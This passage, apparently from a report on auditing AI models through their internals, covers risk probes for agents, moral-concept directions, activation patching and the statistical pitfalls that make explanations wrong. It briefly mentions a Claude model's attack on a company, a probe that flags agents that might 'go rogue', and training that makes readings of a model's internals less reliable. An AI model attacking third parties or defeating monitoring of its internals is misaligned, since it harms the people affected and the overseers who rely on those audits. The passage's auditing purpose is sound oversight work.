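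On the open model GPT-OSS 20B, the risk probe classified 90.3 per cent of the 987 test actions correctly. Labelling every action low-risk would have been correct 88.8 per cent of the time, because 876 of them were low-risk. The number of high-risk actions the probe recognised, 49 of 69, is a more useful measure of what it adds.

Tatsat and Shater chose to run their probes on sparse autoencoder features, although probes on the raw activations were more accurate on the main test data. They argue that features give a reviewer something to inspect after an alarm. Some of the most important features for predicting risk concerned passwords and logins. But several of the most important features for predicting whether a tool was needed had labels such as "numerical values, sequences", which would not help a reviewer much.

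In October 2026 the trade publication Risk.net reported on Barclays' work in this area. Mannix (2026) calls the system a "research setup" in *Barclays built a system to spot AI agents that might go rogue*. Cesa and Cardona Castellanos (2026) interviewed the two analysts about their method in *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability*. The analysts' published tests used open models and public data, and none examined whether a real customer had received a fair decision.

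## Can an auditor identify a model's moral reasoning?

The hiring studies looked for attributes that a decision should ignore, but many ethical requirements also specify what it should take into account. A hospital might require a triage model to give weight to a patient's pain, and an employer might require its screening model to accept caring for a sick parent as a good reason for an employment gap. An auditor who wants to check this from the model's internals has to find where the model represents the relevant moral concept, then show that the representation affects the verdict. Researchers have made much more progress in finding such representations than in showing how they affect verdicts.

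### Directions for moral concepts

Much of this research uses Moral Foundations Theory, which holds that people's moral judgements draw on a handful of intuitive concerns, usually care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Psychologists use questionnaires to measure how much weight a person gives to each, and the answers help predict political views. The theory describes what people value, not what is right, so finding all five concerns in a model would not show that its verdicts are good.

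Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for the five concerns in 14 open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They assembled about 200 short scenarios for each concern and about 200 more in which someone broke a convention without doing anything immoral. As in the hiring studies, each concern's direction was the difference between two averages, here the average activation for that concern's scenarios and the average for comparison scenarios. They scored a new text by how far the activation at its last token lay along that direction.

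The directions were also tested outside these scenarios, on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern. Even the seven models without assistant training separated posts about each concern from merely conventional content. But the gap between the two groups of scores was only 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations, measured at whichever layer separated them best. At the low end, a post about the concern outscores a conventional one only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. That is enough to detect a concept across many posts, but far too little for an auditor to determine whether a model registered a fairness issue in the bookkeeper's application.

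Assistant training widened the gap for care by 0.35 in Llama-3.1-8B but narrowed all five gaps in Qwen2.5-7B, so an auditor would have to repeat the measurements for each new version. For some of the models, the researchers also used sparse autoencoders to split the broad concerns into narrower features. In one Llama model, the features closest to the care direction included some for physical suffering and some for emotional distress.

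The causal evidence comes from steering, which shifted answers to a moral questionnaire roughly in proportion to its strength in 68 of the 70 combinations of model and concern. Steering with just ten autoencoder features had a larger effect than steering with the whole direction in 17 of 20 cases. However, the questionnaire measures the same concerns that the directions represent. A model steered towards care might rate care more highly but still reach the same verdict about a particular patient. As with any steering experiment, the model may also not have used the direction when it answered without steering.

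*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) includes tests of three smaller models on short dilemmas that set two concerns against each other. In one, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony. A probe trained on dilemmas of this kind pointed partly along the directions for care and authority, but most of its direction lay outside both. An auditor who measured only care and authority would therefore miss much of what the model represents about the conflict between them.

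The same study tested whether the concerns fall into the two groups that the theory predicts, one about protecting individuals and one about binding groups together. It found no evidence that they do, but the test could hardly have provided any. With liberty, which the study added, there were six concerns. There are only ten ways to split six concerns into two groups of three, so even a perfect match would have had a 10 per cent chance of arising by luck.

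### Moral considerations or moral wording?

A direction that separates moral texts may respond mainly to their wording. Shi (2026) tested this in *Rule vs. Consequence* by asking about the same action in two ways. One question cited a social rule and asked whether the action was acceptable, and the other asked the model to consider the outcomes for those involved. In three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, Shi found one direction for the type of question and a nearly unrelated one for whether the action was acceptable.

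The probe for question type was perfect on test questions built from the same templates. On 32 newly written questions it got 19 right, which is consistent with guessing, while a simple keyword search got 24. Steering along the direction changed the model's judgements, but steering along two random directions at the same strength changed them about 40 per cent as much. Shi concludes that the models are sensitive to the style of a moral question, but leaves open whether they reason in the corresponding way.

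### An audit of 54 moral prompts

In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) instead identified which neurons became unusually active on 54 moral prompts. A platform from the research organisation Transluce supplied an automatically written description of each neuron. They counted a neuron as ethics-labelled if its description contained a word such as "moral", "harm" or "fairness", except for 88 neurons they excluded by hand.

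The audit distinguishes four things an auditor might want to know. The first is **prevalence**, the share of active neurons with an ethics label, which was about 5 per cent in all four sets of prompts. Nobody can tell whether this is high or low without comparing it with the share for similar prompts on non-moral subjects.

**Ranking** is how near the top the ethics-labelled neurons come when the active neurons are sorted by strength. The highest-ranked one had a median rank of 3 in the two sets of trolley problems, where the model must decide whether to sacrifice one person to save five. In the other two sets, which included policy questions and role-play, the median was 9. Moral vocabulary does not explain the difference, because the highest-ranked ethics-labelled neuron came 78th when a prompt asked the model to rank the moral foundations themselves.

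Dasdan and colleagues suggest that concrete harm to identifiable people brings these neurons to the top of the ranking. But the platform measured activity over the model's answer as well as the prompt, so the neurons may have responded to moral language that the model wrote itself. The ranking also depends heavily on one neuron, whose description mentions ethical dilemmas and saving people. If that neuron loses its label, the medians for the two trolley sets rise from 3 to 6 and 7. Automatic descriptions often contain errors, so a finding that depends this much on one of them is fragile.

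**Behaviour** is what the model recommends. Of its 31 answers to the trolley problems, 19 favoured intervening, one opposed it and 11 made no definite recommendation. The model opposed intervening in a case where doing so would have killed a homeless person to save five wealthy people. The researchers kept only one answer per prompt, and a second run might have produced different answers.

**Causal contribution** is whether the ethics-labelled neurons affect the verdict, and the study did not measure it. Observation alone can't settle the question, however many neurons an auditor records. Suppose that a trolley problem activates an ethics-labelled neuron with strength m and a feature for "five is more than one" with strength c. Two possible models compute the score for intervening like this:

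Model A: score = 2c

Model B: score = 2m

If m and c are both 1 in every trolley problem, the two models have identical activations and identical scores. An auditor could collect thousands of prompts without learning which model she had. If she sets m to 0 and changes nothing else, Model A still scores 2, while Model B scores 0.

The opposite mistake is also possible. A neuron with a purely medical description may carry the information that a patient is in pain, and that information may determine the verdict. Dasdan and colleagues therefore reject the inference that ethics plays a small part in the model, even though only 5 per cent of its active neurons have an ethics label.

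### Interventions on moral choices

A few studies have changed a model's activations and measured the effect on a moral choice or judgement. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) used the Dictator Game, in which one player decides how much of a sum to give to another. Patching selected features from a run with a generous prompt into a run with a selfish one made the model give more, and the reverse patch made it give less. These features affect the choice, but they may represent the prompt's generous or selfish tone rather than any concern for the other player.

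*Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) examined the Knobe effect, the tendency to call a side effect intentional if it is harmful but not if it is helpful. In versions of Llama and Mistral, replacing activations in the fine-tuned models with those from the pretrained models reduced the gap between the two judgements from 1.6 to 0. This locates the bias in certain layers, but replacing a whole activation does not show which consideration the model used.

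Researchers can be more specific about very small networks. *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) used a two-layer transformer trained on the Moral Machine, a survey about whom a self-driving car should spare. The researchers searched for the neurons that compute which group of people has the greater moral weight, and selected 45 of the 256 in one layer. They built the network for this study, and it handles only one kind of decision.

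### Do stated moral reasons match the computation?

It would be easier for an auditor to look for a model's moral reasoning in the reasons it writes. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) had GPT-5, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B reason about moral scenarios in four written steps. For each step, another language model divided 100 points among five ethical theories according to how much the step drew on each. The highest-scoring theory changed in 55 to 58 per cent of transitions from one step to the next, and it stayed the same throughout in only about one response in six.

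Many of the switches may be small changes in a mixture, because the leading theory most often received only about 35 points, when an even split would give it 20. Mixing theories doesn't seem to be a fault. In a separate test on six OpenAI models, restricting step-by-step reasoning to a single theory lowered accuracy from 60.8 to 53.4 per cent.

The researchers then trained probes to predict the mixture of theories from the activations of the two open models. The probes did best at layer 63 of 81 in Llama and layer 17 of 81 in Qwen, where their prediction error was 17 to 22 per cent lower than for a guess based only on the step number. Each activation came from the end of a step the model had just written, and the labels came from the text of the same step. The probes may therefore have detected only what the text was about. That would be possible even if the text had no influence on the verdict,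 so the lower error doesn't show that the written reasons reflect the model's internal reasoning.

Steering did not settle the question. In both models, unsteered responses that stuck to one theory were slightly more accurate than those that switched. Steering widened this advantage from 2.8 to 4.0 points in Qwen but turned Llama's 1.3-point advantage into a 0.2-point disadvantage. The steered models also ran at lower numerical precision than the unsteered ones, which may explain some of the change.

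Huang and colleagues also found that the layers where a probe identifies the theories most accurately are not the ones where intervening seems to have the most effect, although they only estimated that effect. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) reports a similar mismatch for moral information in a 7-billion-parameter model, but its analysis was exploratory and had no controls. An auditor who uses a probe to decide where to intervene may therefore pick the wrong layer.

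Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, compared the reasons 13 models gave with the choices they made. The researchers classified more than 600 answers by Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. The top two stages accounted for 86 per cent of the answers, compared with about 20 per cent for human adults. Some models also gave high-stage reasons for choices that the researchers rated as low-stage. The researchers call this "moral ventriloquism", meaning that training has taught the models to sound morally mature without the reasoning to match.

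The evidence for that description is weak. Kohlberg's stages classify the reasons for a choice, and people at very different stages can make the same choice, so rating the choice itself as low-stage is questionable. High-stage language resembles what developers train assistants to produce, but an answer can follow from a principle even if the model learned the wording in training. Kasat and colleagues accept that they would need mechanistic evidence to establish their interpretation.

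Stronger evidence comes from changing details that should not affect a moral judgment. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) added short, irrelevant passages before moral questions, such as a description of a foul smell. In clear-cut scenarios, unpleasant passages lowered the probability that Llama-3.2-3B would choose the moral action by about 30 percentage points. But compared with a neutral passage, the drop was at most 9 points in any model, so most of Llama's change came from adding any passage at all. In a test on longer everyday disputes, the passages shifted the verdicts but hardly changed which moral values the models cited, so a reader of those explanations would have seen little sign of the influence.

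*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that asking models to deliberate explicitly made their verdicts only slightly more stable.

### Causal responsibility as a criterion

Dasdan and colleagues propose a standard called "mechanistic alignment" that would address both problems. A model meets it for a given class of moral problems if the features that carry ethically relevant information cause its conclusions, and still do when irrelevant wording changes. The model would not need any neurons devoted to ethics. A medical feature would qualify if it represents that a patient is in pain and the model's conclusion depends on that feature.

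This criterion is a better target than the number or rank of ethics-labelled neurons because an auditor can test it by intervening. It also goes beyond checking that verdicts are stable, since it would distinguish Model A from Model B even if they responded identically to every rewording in a test.

To apply the criterion, someone first has to decide which facts are relevant and which wording is not, and people disagree about the moral standard that should settle this. For example, some versions of the audit's trolley problems replaced the lever with bribery or deception, which many people would regard as a moral difference.

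Causal responsibility is also a matter of degree. Pain might account for 60 per cent of a change in the verdict and an irrelevant detail for another 30, so an auditor would need a limit on the influence of irrelevant features as well as a minimum for relevant ones. A model could still pass by using the right information in the wrong way. If it recommended whichever action caused more pain, its features for pain would be fully responsible for its verdicts, so the criterion can be at most one requirement among several.

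### An experiment to test it

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model gives weight to serious harm when it judges a broken promise. She writes a scenario in which a shop manager has promised an employee the afternoon off but can help a customer with a faulty product only by breaking the promise. She varies whether the fault could cause a serious injury or a minor inconvenience, and whether the shop sells bicycles or cookers. The type of shop should not affect the judgment, so before anyone runs the model, a panel of people checks that the bicycle and cooker versions are morally equivalent.

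The auditor records S, the log ratio of "yes" to "no" when she asks whether the manager may break the promise. These are invented results:

| | Serious injury | Minor inconvenience |
|---|---|---|
| Bicycles | 1.9 | −0.6 |
| Cookers | 1.6 | −0.9 |

The severity of the harm changes S by 2.5 and the product changes it by 0.3. So far this is a behavioural test, and the model has done well.

Next, she uses a separate set of scenarios to find a direction for serious harm. She runs the version with the cooker and the minor inconvenience again, but replaces the activation's component along that direction with its value from the version with the bicycle and the serious injury. She does this at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything. If S rises from −0.9 to 1.1, the patch has recovered

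(1.1 + 0.9) ÷ (1.6 + 0.9) = 2.0 ÷ 2.5 = 80%

of the effect of serious harm, using a value taken from a story about a different product. She then does the reverse, putting the component from the bicycle version with the minor inconvenience into the cooker version with the serious injury. If S falls from 1.6 to −0.2, the model has lost 72 per cent of the effect, so other parts of the network don't fully compensate.

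She also needs controls. Patches of the same size along random directions should have little effect, though Shi's results show why the auditor can't assume this. Patching the component for the product should change S by no more than about 0.3. The harm patch also shouldn't change the model's answers to unrelated questions, such as what the shop sells. She would repeat these tests over many scenarios, including some with products and settings that weren't used to find the direction.

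If the harm patch worked only between versions about the same product, the model might represent harm differently in each setting. That would not in itself violate the criterion, but the auditor would have to test each setting separately. It would be more worrying if patching harm had no effect but patching the product did. The model's good behaviour in the first test would then depend on something other than harm, and the auditor would have no reason to expect it to continue with a new product.

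### What remains undone on frontier models

The largest models in these internal studies have about 70 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues could study GPT-5 only through its outputs, and Kasat and colleagues studied only the answers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Developers have the access to run the full experiment on their own frontier models. Anthropic's edits to the transcript of Claude Opus 4.7's attack on a real company resemble the behavioural half of the experiment. The other half would be to find how the model represented harm to the company and patch that representation to see whether it influenced the decision to attack.

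Long written reasoning makes such a test harder. In the promise example, the model answers immediately, so the auditor can compare two scores. A frontier model may write thousands of words first, and a patch at the end of the prompt can change an early sentence, which can then change everything after it. The auditor would have to run each version many times and compare how often the model reached each verdict. She would also have to find out whether the patch affected the verdict through the written reasoning or in some other way, perhaps by holding the text fixed in some runs and letting the model write new text in others.

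## How can an explanation of a model's internals be wrong?

In the broken-promise example, patching a direction for serious harm recovered 80 per cent of that harm's effect on the verdict. An auditor could reasonably report that the model gives weight to harm, but she could be wrong even if her code and arithmetic were correct. Her patch may have put the network into a state that no real prompt produces, or another circuit may explain the same numbers just as well. Researchers have documented many failures of this kind, including convincing explanations of networks that had never learned anything.

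### The dead salmon

In a 2009 experiment, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it pictures of people interacting, and asked it what those people were feeling. The standard analysis of the time found spots in the salmon's brain where the signal seemed to track the pictures. The analysis tested a great many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from this experiment and argues that research on neural networks has the same weakness, along with some deeper ones.

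Suppose an auditor wants to know which features of a hiring model respond to an applicant's gender. Her sparse autoencoder has 10,000 features, and she tests each at a 1 per cent threshold, which means that a feature with no link to gender has a 1 per cent chance of passing. Even if no feature has any such link, she should expect

10,000 × 0.01 = 100

hits. Among 100 labels there will probably be a few, such as "caring for others" or "assertive tone", that seem to make sense, and those are the ones likely to end up in her report.

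If 150 features pass, about 100 of them are probably chance hits, but she can't tell which. She can divide the threshold by the number of tests, which is called the Bonferroni correction. At 0.01 ÷ 10,000, or one in a million, the chance of any false hit is at most 1 per cent, but real features with modest effects will fail too. Or she can retest the 150 on new applications. Only about one of the 100 chance hits would pass again, while most features with a reasonably strong link would. The same arithmetic applies to layers, attention heads and prompts, so an audit report has to give the number of things the auditor tried as well as the ones that worked.

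### Convincing explanations of untrained networks

Correcting for the number of tests would have removed the apparent brain activity in the dead salmon, but it doesn't help when a signal is real but doesn't come from anything the network learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes an experiment on BERT, an older language model from Google, with all its weights set to random values. Although this network had learned nothing, probes could still tell positive film reviews from negative ones more often than chance. This is probably because even random weights give different words different activations, so the probe itself can learn to pick out words such as "awful".

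A fairer test compares the trained network with randomised copies instead of with guessing:

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well) ÷ (1 + number of copies)

A small p-value means that the copies rarely match the trained network. With 20 copies, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, just under 5 per cent, so 20 copies are enough for a test at the 5 per cent level.

The researchers used 100 randomised copies. On film reviews, every layer of the trained BERT did far better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the copies. On parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable. The researchers also probed a small model, Pythia-160M, for the latitude and longitude of places from their names. This time they kept the trained word vectors in the copies and randomised only the layers. The word vectors alone accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation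 in location. The trained model's last layers did better than the randomised ones, so the model had learned some geography beyond what was in the word vectors, but comparing those layers with guessing would have made them seem to add far more.

Other methods share this problem with probes. The same paper cites work in which sparse autoencoders found interpretable-looking features in randomly initialised transformers, and other work in which saliency maps stayed plausible after researchers randomised the network's weights.

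Suppose a probe for employment gaps does no better on the employer's model than on a randomised copy. The auditor can then say that the application mentions a gap, but not that the model has learned to recognise one. The model may still mark applicants down using words that pass through both networks equally well. Comparing the model with a randomised copy helps to test whether training built a representation, while patching can test whether the decision depends on it.

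The paper proposes treating every explanation as a statistical estimate. On this view an explanation is a simplified stand-in for the network, and a good one gives the right answers to questions such as "what would the score be without this attention head?" Its error is

L(e) = average of D(network's answer, explanation's answer)

where e is the explanation, D measures how far apart two answers are, and the average runs over a chosen set of questions. Researchers would state which questions they chose, what kinds of explanation they considered and how they measured the error. They would then report how large the remaining error is, how uncertain the result is and which other explanations do equally well.

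In the earlier patching example, one head recovered 75 per cent of the effect of swapping one pair of names. Under this proposal, the auditor would report the range across many pairs of names, along with results for randomly chosen heads. She could still pick questions that suit her preferred explanation, as the paper acknowledges, but readers could see that she had. The proposal exempts exploratory work, which is meant to generate hypotheses. That seems right for research, but the exemption would not cover a finding that counts for or against a vendor, because such a finding is no longer exploratory.

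### Patches and features that mislead

A probe can detect information that the model never uses, so researchers usually check its findings with a causal test. But some causal tests can create an effect that does not occur in normal use.

Suppose an activation at one layer consists of two numbers. The first is 1 if the applicant has an employment gap and 0 if not, but no later part of the network uses it. The network subtracts twice the second number from the score, but that number is 0 for every real application. The gap affects the decision by some other route. The auditor tests the direction halfway between the two axes, (0.71, 0.71).

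With a gap the activation is (1, 0), and without one it is (0, 0). The first has a component of 0.71 along the auditor's direction. When she patches that component into the application without a gap, the activation becomes

(0, 0) + 0.71 × (0.71, 0.71) = (0.5, 0.5)

The second number now has a value that it never takes on a real application, and the score falls by 1. The auditor wrongly concludes that the gap reaches the decision through this direction. She could have caught the error by replacing the whole activation, because putting (1, 0) in place of (0, 0) leaves the score unchanged. The patch in the broken-promise experiment also replaced only one component, so it needs the same check.

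Makelov and colleagues described illusions of this kind in 2023. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) recount one reply, that an explanation found this way still lets researchers predict and control the model. That might satisfy an engineer who only wants to steer the model, but not an auditor, who has to explain how the model handled an application without any patching.

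A feature can stay inactive in cases that its label describes. Lan and colleagues attribute some of these failures to absorption, in which a more specific feature activates in place of a general one. For example, a feature labelled "employment gap" might stay inactive for career breaks after childbirth because a parental leave feature activates instead. If the auditor switched off the "employment gap" feature and saw no change in the bookkeeper's score, the auditor might wrongly conclude that the gap had not affected it.

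People can't find the cases a feature misses by looking at the texts they used to label it. Lan and colleagues recommend measuring recall, the share of true cases on which the feature responds. If it responds to 150 of 200 applications with a gap, its recall is 75 per cent, and the auditor should look at what the other 50 have in common.

### Two accounts of the same network

Even careful researchers with full access to a small network can reach conflicting conclusions. In the best-known case, a network with one hidden layer learned to combine permutations. A permutation is a way of reordering a list, and five items have 120 of them. Given two permutations, the network had to output the single permutation that has the same effect as applying one after the other.

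According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), the network represents each permutation as a matrix, multiplies the two matrices and converts the product back into a permutation. The paper gave four lines of evidence for this. Stander, Yu and colleagues rebuilt the same set-up in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) and found a different algorithm. In their account, neurons sort permutations into groups that share some property, such as having item 1 in fifth place. A typical neuron becomes active when a particular item is certainly not in a particular place in the result. With five items and five places there are 25 such facts, and together they identify the answer.

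Both papers passed peer review. Stander and colleagues also tested their account with causal experiments. They wrote that it is "incredibly difficult" to be confident about one's conclusions, even in such a simple setting.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both papers had missed. The matrices shuffle a small set of vectors among themselves, and each neuron's activity depends on where a permutation sends one of those vectors. The activity therefore depends on the entries of a matrix, as the first paper found, and is the same for every permutation that sends the vector to the same place, as the second paper found. Both papers had described individual neurons correctly, but the first had not explained how the neurons carry out the multiplication, and the second had left many of the weights unexplained.

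Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' causal experiments on a network that the second account could not fit, and the results were in the same direction as before. Passing these experiments was therefore only weak evidence for the second account, although they could have exposed some wrong accounts. An auditor who receives an explanation with a list of successful interventions should ask whether a rival explanation would have passed them too.

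### Many circuits for one behaviour

In the permutation case, a third team found a more complete explanation. But sometimes a great many explanations pass the usual tests. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available evidence is enough to determine a single value for it, and Méloux and colleagues asked whether explanations of networks are identifiable in this sense.

Researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that each reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly on their own, and on average they could interpret each circuit as about 536 different arrangements of logic gates. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for places where the network might implement them. Both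 algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 ways altogether.

The median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and no network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, though the reduction levelled off after four gates. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

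Méloux and colleagues stress that these are toy networks, and language models may be different. They argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at larger scale should show why.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example that is easy to adapt to hiring. Suppose parts A and B of a model each record whether an applicant has an employment gap, and the model rejects the applicant if either part records one. One auditor switches off everything except A, sees the same decisions as before, and reports that A is the circuit producing them. Another auditor does the same with B and reports that B is the circuit. The two explanations are equally simple, so a preference for simplicity can't decide between them.

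A further experiment can distinguish between these explanations. The auditors take an application without a gap and set A to the value it would have with one. The model now rejects the applicant. An explanation that includes only B predicts no change, so it is wrong. The reverse experiment rules out the explanation that includes only A, leaving the one that includes both. In a large network, however, nobody knows in advance which experiments will distinguish the possible explanations.

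A second auditor can still reproduce the measured effect of patching a given head on a given set of prompts. But the question of where the model handles employment gaps may have no unique answer. The rejected bookkeeper may not care whether A or B recorded her gap, since it counted against her either way, but she would care if the model treated the gap as a sign of illness under one well-fitting explanation and as lost practice under another. An auditor should report what all the surviving explanations have in common and where they differ.

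### When the mapping does the work

Some researchers hoped that a stricter standard, causal abstraction, would settle which algorithm a network uses. A researcher proposes an algorithm and a mapping from its variables to parts of the network's activations. She then changes a variable in the algorithm, makes the corresponding change in the network, and checks whether the two outputs match. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of these tests in which they do. If it is 100 per cent, the network seems to be running the proposed algorithm.

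Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this standard can't distinguish between algorithms for the same task if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated. Under their assumptions, for any algorithm for a task and any network that performs it, some mapping will match the two perfectly. The most important assumption is that each layer keeps different inputs distinguishable. The activations then still contain everything about the input, so a sufficiently complicated mapping can compute the algorithm's output and set the activations to make the network produce it. The other assumptions are mostly technical, and the researchers argue that real models come close to meeting them.

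They also showed that such mappings can be learned in practice. Their language models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". A flexible mapping reached 100 per cent accuracy on models with random weights, even though those models could not do the task.

But when Sutter and colleagues tested a mapping on names that were not in its training data, it failed. Testing on new inputs can therefore show that a mapping has memorised its training examples. The proof also no longer applies if the mapping is restricted to linear operations, such as rotating the activations. In the largest model they tested, linear mappings did well only once the model had learned the task.

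A linear mapping will miss anything the network stores in a more complicated form. Even linear mappings sometimes scored higher on the task than the model itself, which suggests that they too can supply part of the answer.

The result doesn't affect most of the patching and steering experiments in earlier sections, because they swap whole activations or work along linear directions. But it means that an auditor can conclude little from a high interchange-intervention accuracy alone. She also needs to know what kind of mapping produced it, how well the same kind performs on an untrained network, and whether the mapping works on names and wordings not used to fit it.

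### Checks an auditor can ask for

Testing explanations on new inputs is useful for much more than causal abstraction. If an explanation of how a model handles employment gaps is based on résumés that list dates in a column, the auditor can test it on applications that mention the gap only in a cover letter. She can also write counterfactual pairs that separate factors that usually occur together, such as one application with a gap but no childcare and another with childcare but no gap. Lan and colleagues recommend using randomly chosen cases and reporting the failures, to guard against selecting only favourable examples.

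Circuits need tests of both sufficiency and necessity. A circuit is sufficient if it reproduces the behaviour with the rest of the network switched off. One common test of necessity requires that removing any part k from the circuit C makes it less accurate:

error(C without k) > error(C), for every k in C

In the model with two routes, the circuit that contains only A passes both tests because it reproduces every decision by itself and stops working if A is removed. Yet switching off A in the complete model doesn't change any decisions, because B is still there. The auditor therefore has to run the removal test on the complete model as well, and look for a substitute for A if the decisions stay the same.

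A second team that repeats an analysis can reveal choices the first team did not know it was making. Neuroscientists learned this when different groups analysed the same brain scans to answer the same question and got different results. The second team should write its own prompts and choose its own baselines, because rerunning the vendor's code would only confirm that the code works. Developers can also train models in ways that make readings of their internals less reliable, so both teams need to examine the version in use.

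Journals and conferences have little room for small replications and negative results, so these often appear in forum posts or private messages, if at all. In 2026, Lan and colleagues proposed collecting them on a public platform where researchers could challenge or extend a claim at any time after publication. They call this continuous reviewing. Practices that proved useful there would become guidelines for professional auditors, similar to the guidelines biologists agreed on for the minimum information to report about gene-expression experiments.

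The platform would also record the specific experiments and assumptions each claim depends on. If a probe turned out to detect women rather than employment gaps, the platform would warn everyone relying on it. This may be the most valuable part of the proposal for an auditor, because an explanation can be found wrong years after a report has cited it.

The platform is still a plan, and it would depend on volunteers who get little credit for their work. It would also be hard to use on a commercial model that outsiders can't examine. Lan and colleagues themselves warn that a study can pass a checklist and still be wrong.

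### From a mechanism to a proof

One way to use an explanation without having to trust it is to turn it into a mathematical guarantee of the model's accuracy. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) did this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 transformers, each with one layer, one attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63.

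There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Running a model on all of them proves its exact accuracy, which is 99.92 per cent on average, and requires no understanding of how the model works. But this takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations, and a language model would have far too many possible inputs to test them all.

Understanding the mechanism allows a shorter proof. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next smaller one, then copies what it attends to, so the model usually outputs the largest number. The order of the numbers hardly matters. Gross and colleagues also proved that a model of this kind gets a list right if it gets a set of simpler lists right, each with at most three different numbers. A proof using these facts needs about 2²⁵ operations, some four million times fewer, and guarantees an average accuracy of at least 95.3 per cent.

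Wherever the explanation is incomplete, the proof assumes the worst case. If the explanation ignores a small effect of word order, for instance, the proof assigns that effect the most damaging possible value. A poor explanation therefore gives a weak guarantee but never a false one, a property none of the other checks has.

Relying more heavily on the explanation made the proofs shorter but the guarantees weaker. One proof needed only about 2²¹ operations but guaranteed just 70 per cent accuracy, and some of the shortest proofs guaranteed close to zero. The guarantees weakened mainly because small unexplained effects accumulated. These effects tend to cancel out in a real network, but without an explanation of why, a proof has to allow for the case where they all add up. Deeper networks would probably make this worse, since each layer can amplify the errors of the one before.

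Wu and colleagues used the method to judge the rival accounts of the permutation network. They trained 100 networks on permutations of five items. The account based on sorting permutations into groups gave a guarantee of 0 per cent for every network. Their own account gave a guarantee of at least 95 per cent for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time it took to check every input.

For roughly half of the networks, the mathematicians' explanation guaranteed nothing either. When they examined these networks, they found that many did not work as described, although the explanation had seemed complete. A weak guarantee is not conclusive evidence against an explanation, however, because the mathematicians may have been too pessimistic when they converted the explanation into a proof. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method as a general test for causal explanations of networks.

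A proof of this kind can cover any formally defined property. For example, an auditor might want to prove that swapping one name for another never changes an applicant's score by more than 0.1. This property is precise enough to define formally, but the proof would have to cover every application the model could receive, in a network with dozens of layers. To prove that the model treats applicants fairly, the auditor would first need a definition of fairness that a computer could check.

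## How much of a frontier model can be analysed?

Gross and colleagues could build a proof on their explanation because their transformers had one layer and did one simple task. Nobody has anything close to a complete explanation of a frontier model. An auditor can still find and confirm a fault without examining the whole model, but if she reports that the model has no such fault, there could still be one in the part she didn't examine.

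Bayes' rule gives the size of the difference. Let c be the coverage, here the share of the relevant computation that she can explain. Suppose she would recognise the fault anywhere in that share, and that the fault is equally likely to be anywhere. If she finds nothing, then

odds of a fault afterwards = odds before × (1 − c)

Suppose the odds that a model has a particular fault are 1 to 99. If an auditor analyses 25 per cent of the model and doesn't find the fault, the odds fall only to 0.75 to 99. She would have to analyse 90 per cent to cut them to a tenth. These figures are optimistic, because a fault that has survived earlier checks is more likely to be in a part that the tools handle badly.

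### What the coverage figures count

In March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues reported that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The share of the model's computation explained is smaller, because even a successful graph leaves out how the model computed its attention patterns, whatever the error nodes stand for, and the features that pruning removed.

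*Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, cites a far lower estimate by Jacob Hilton, who is at the Alignment Research Center. In 2026 he put the understood share of a top model's inner workings at under 0.01 per cent. His figure can only be a rough judgement, because there is no agreed unit for "inner workings". Cammarata estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published that October, that about 90 per cent of neurons have one main job. The two estimates could both be right, since someone can know what most neurons respond to and still not know how the neurons produce a decision.

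### Why size hurts absence claims most

The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, has 30 million features. An analyst who spent one minute on each would need 500,000 hours, or about 250 working years. An auditor looking for a fault can skip nearly all of them by searching the labels for "employment gap" or "parental leave" and testing the matching features. But to report that no feature penalises employment gaps, she has to trust all 30 million labels and trust that the transcoder learned a feature for everything the model represents.

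Features also interact. Suppose one responds to employment gaps and another to long commutes, and the model lowers the score only when both are active. Each looks harmless alone. Thirty million features form about 450 trillion pairs, not counting larger groups. An auditor who starts from a suspicious rejection can trace back from the score to the few combinations that mattered in that case, but without such a case has no way to tell which combinations to check.

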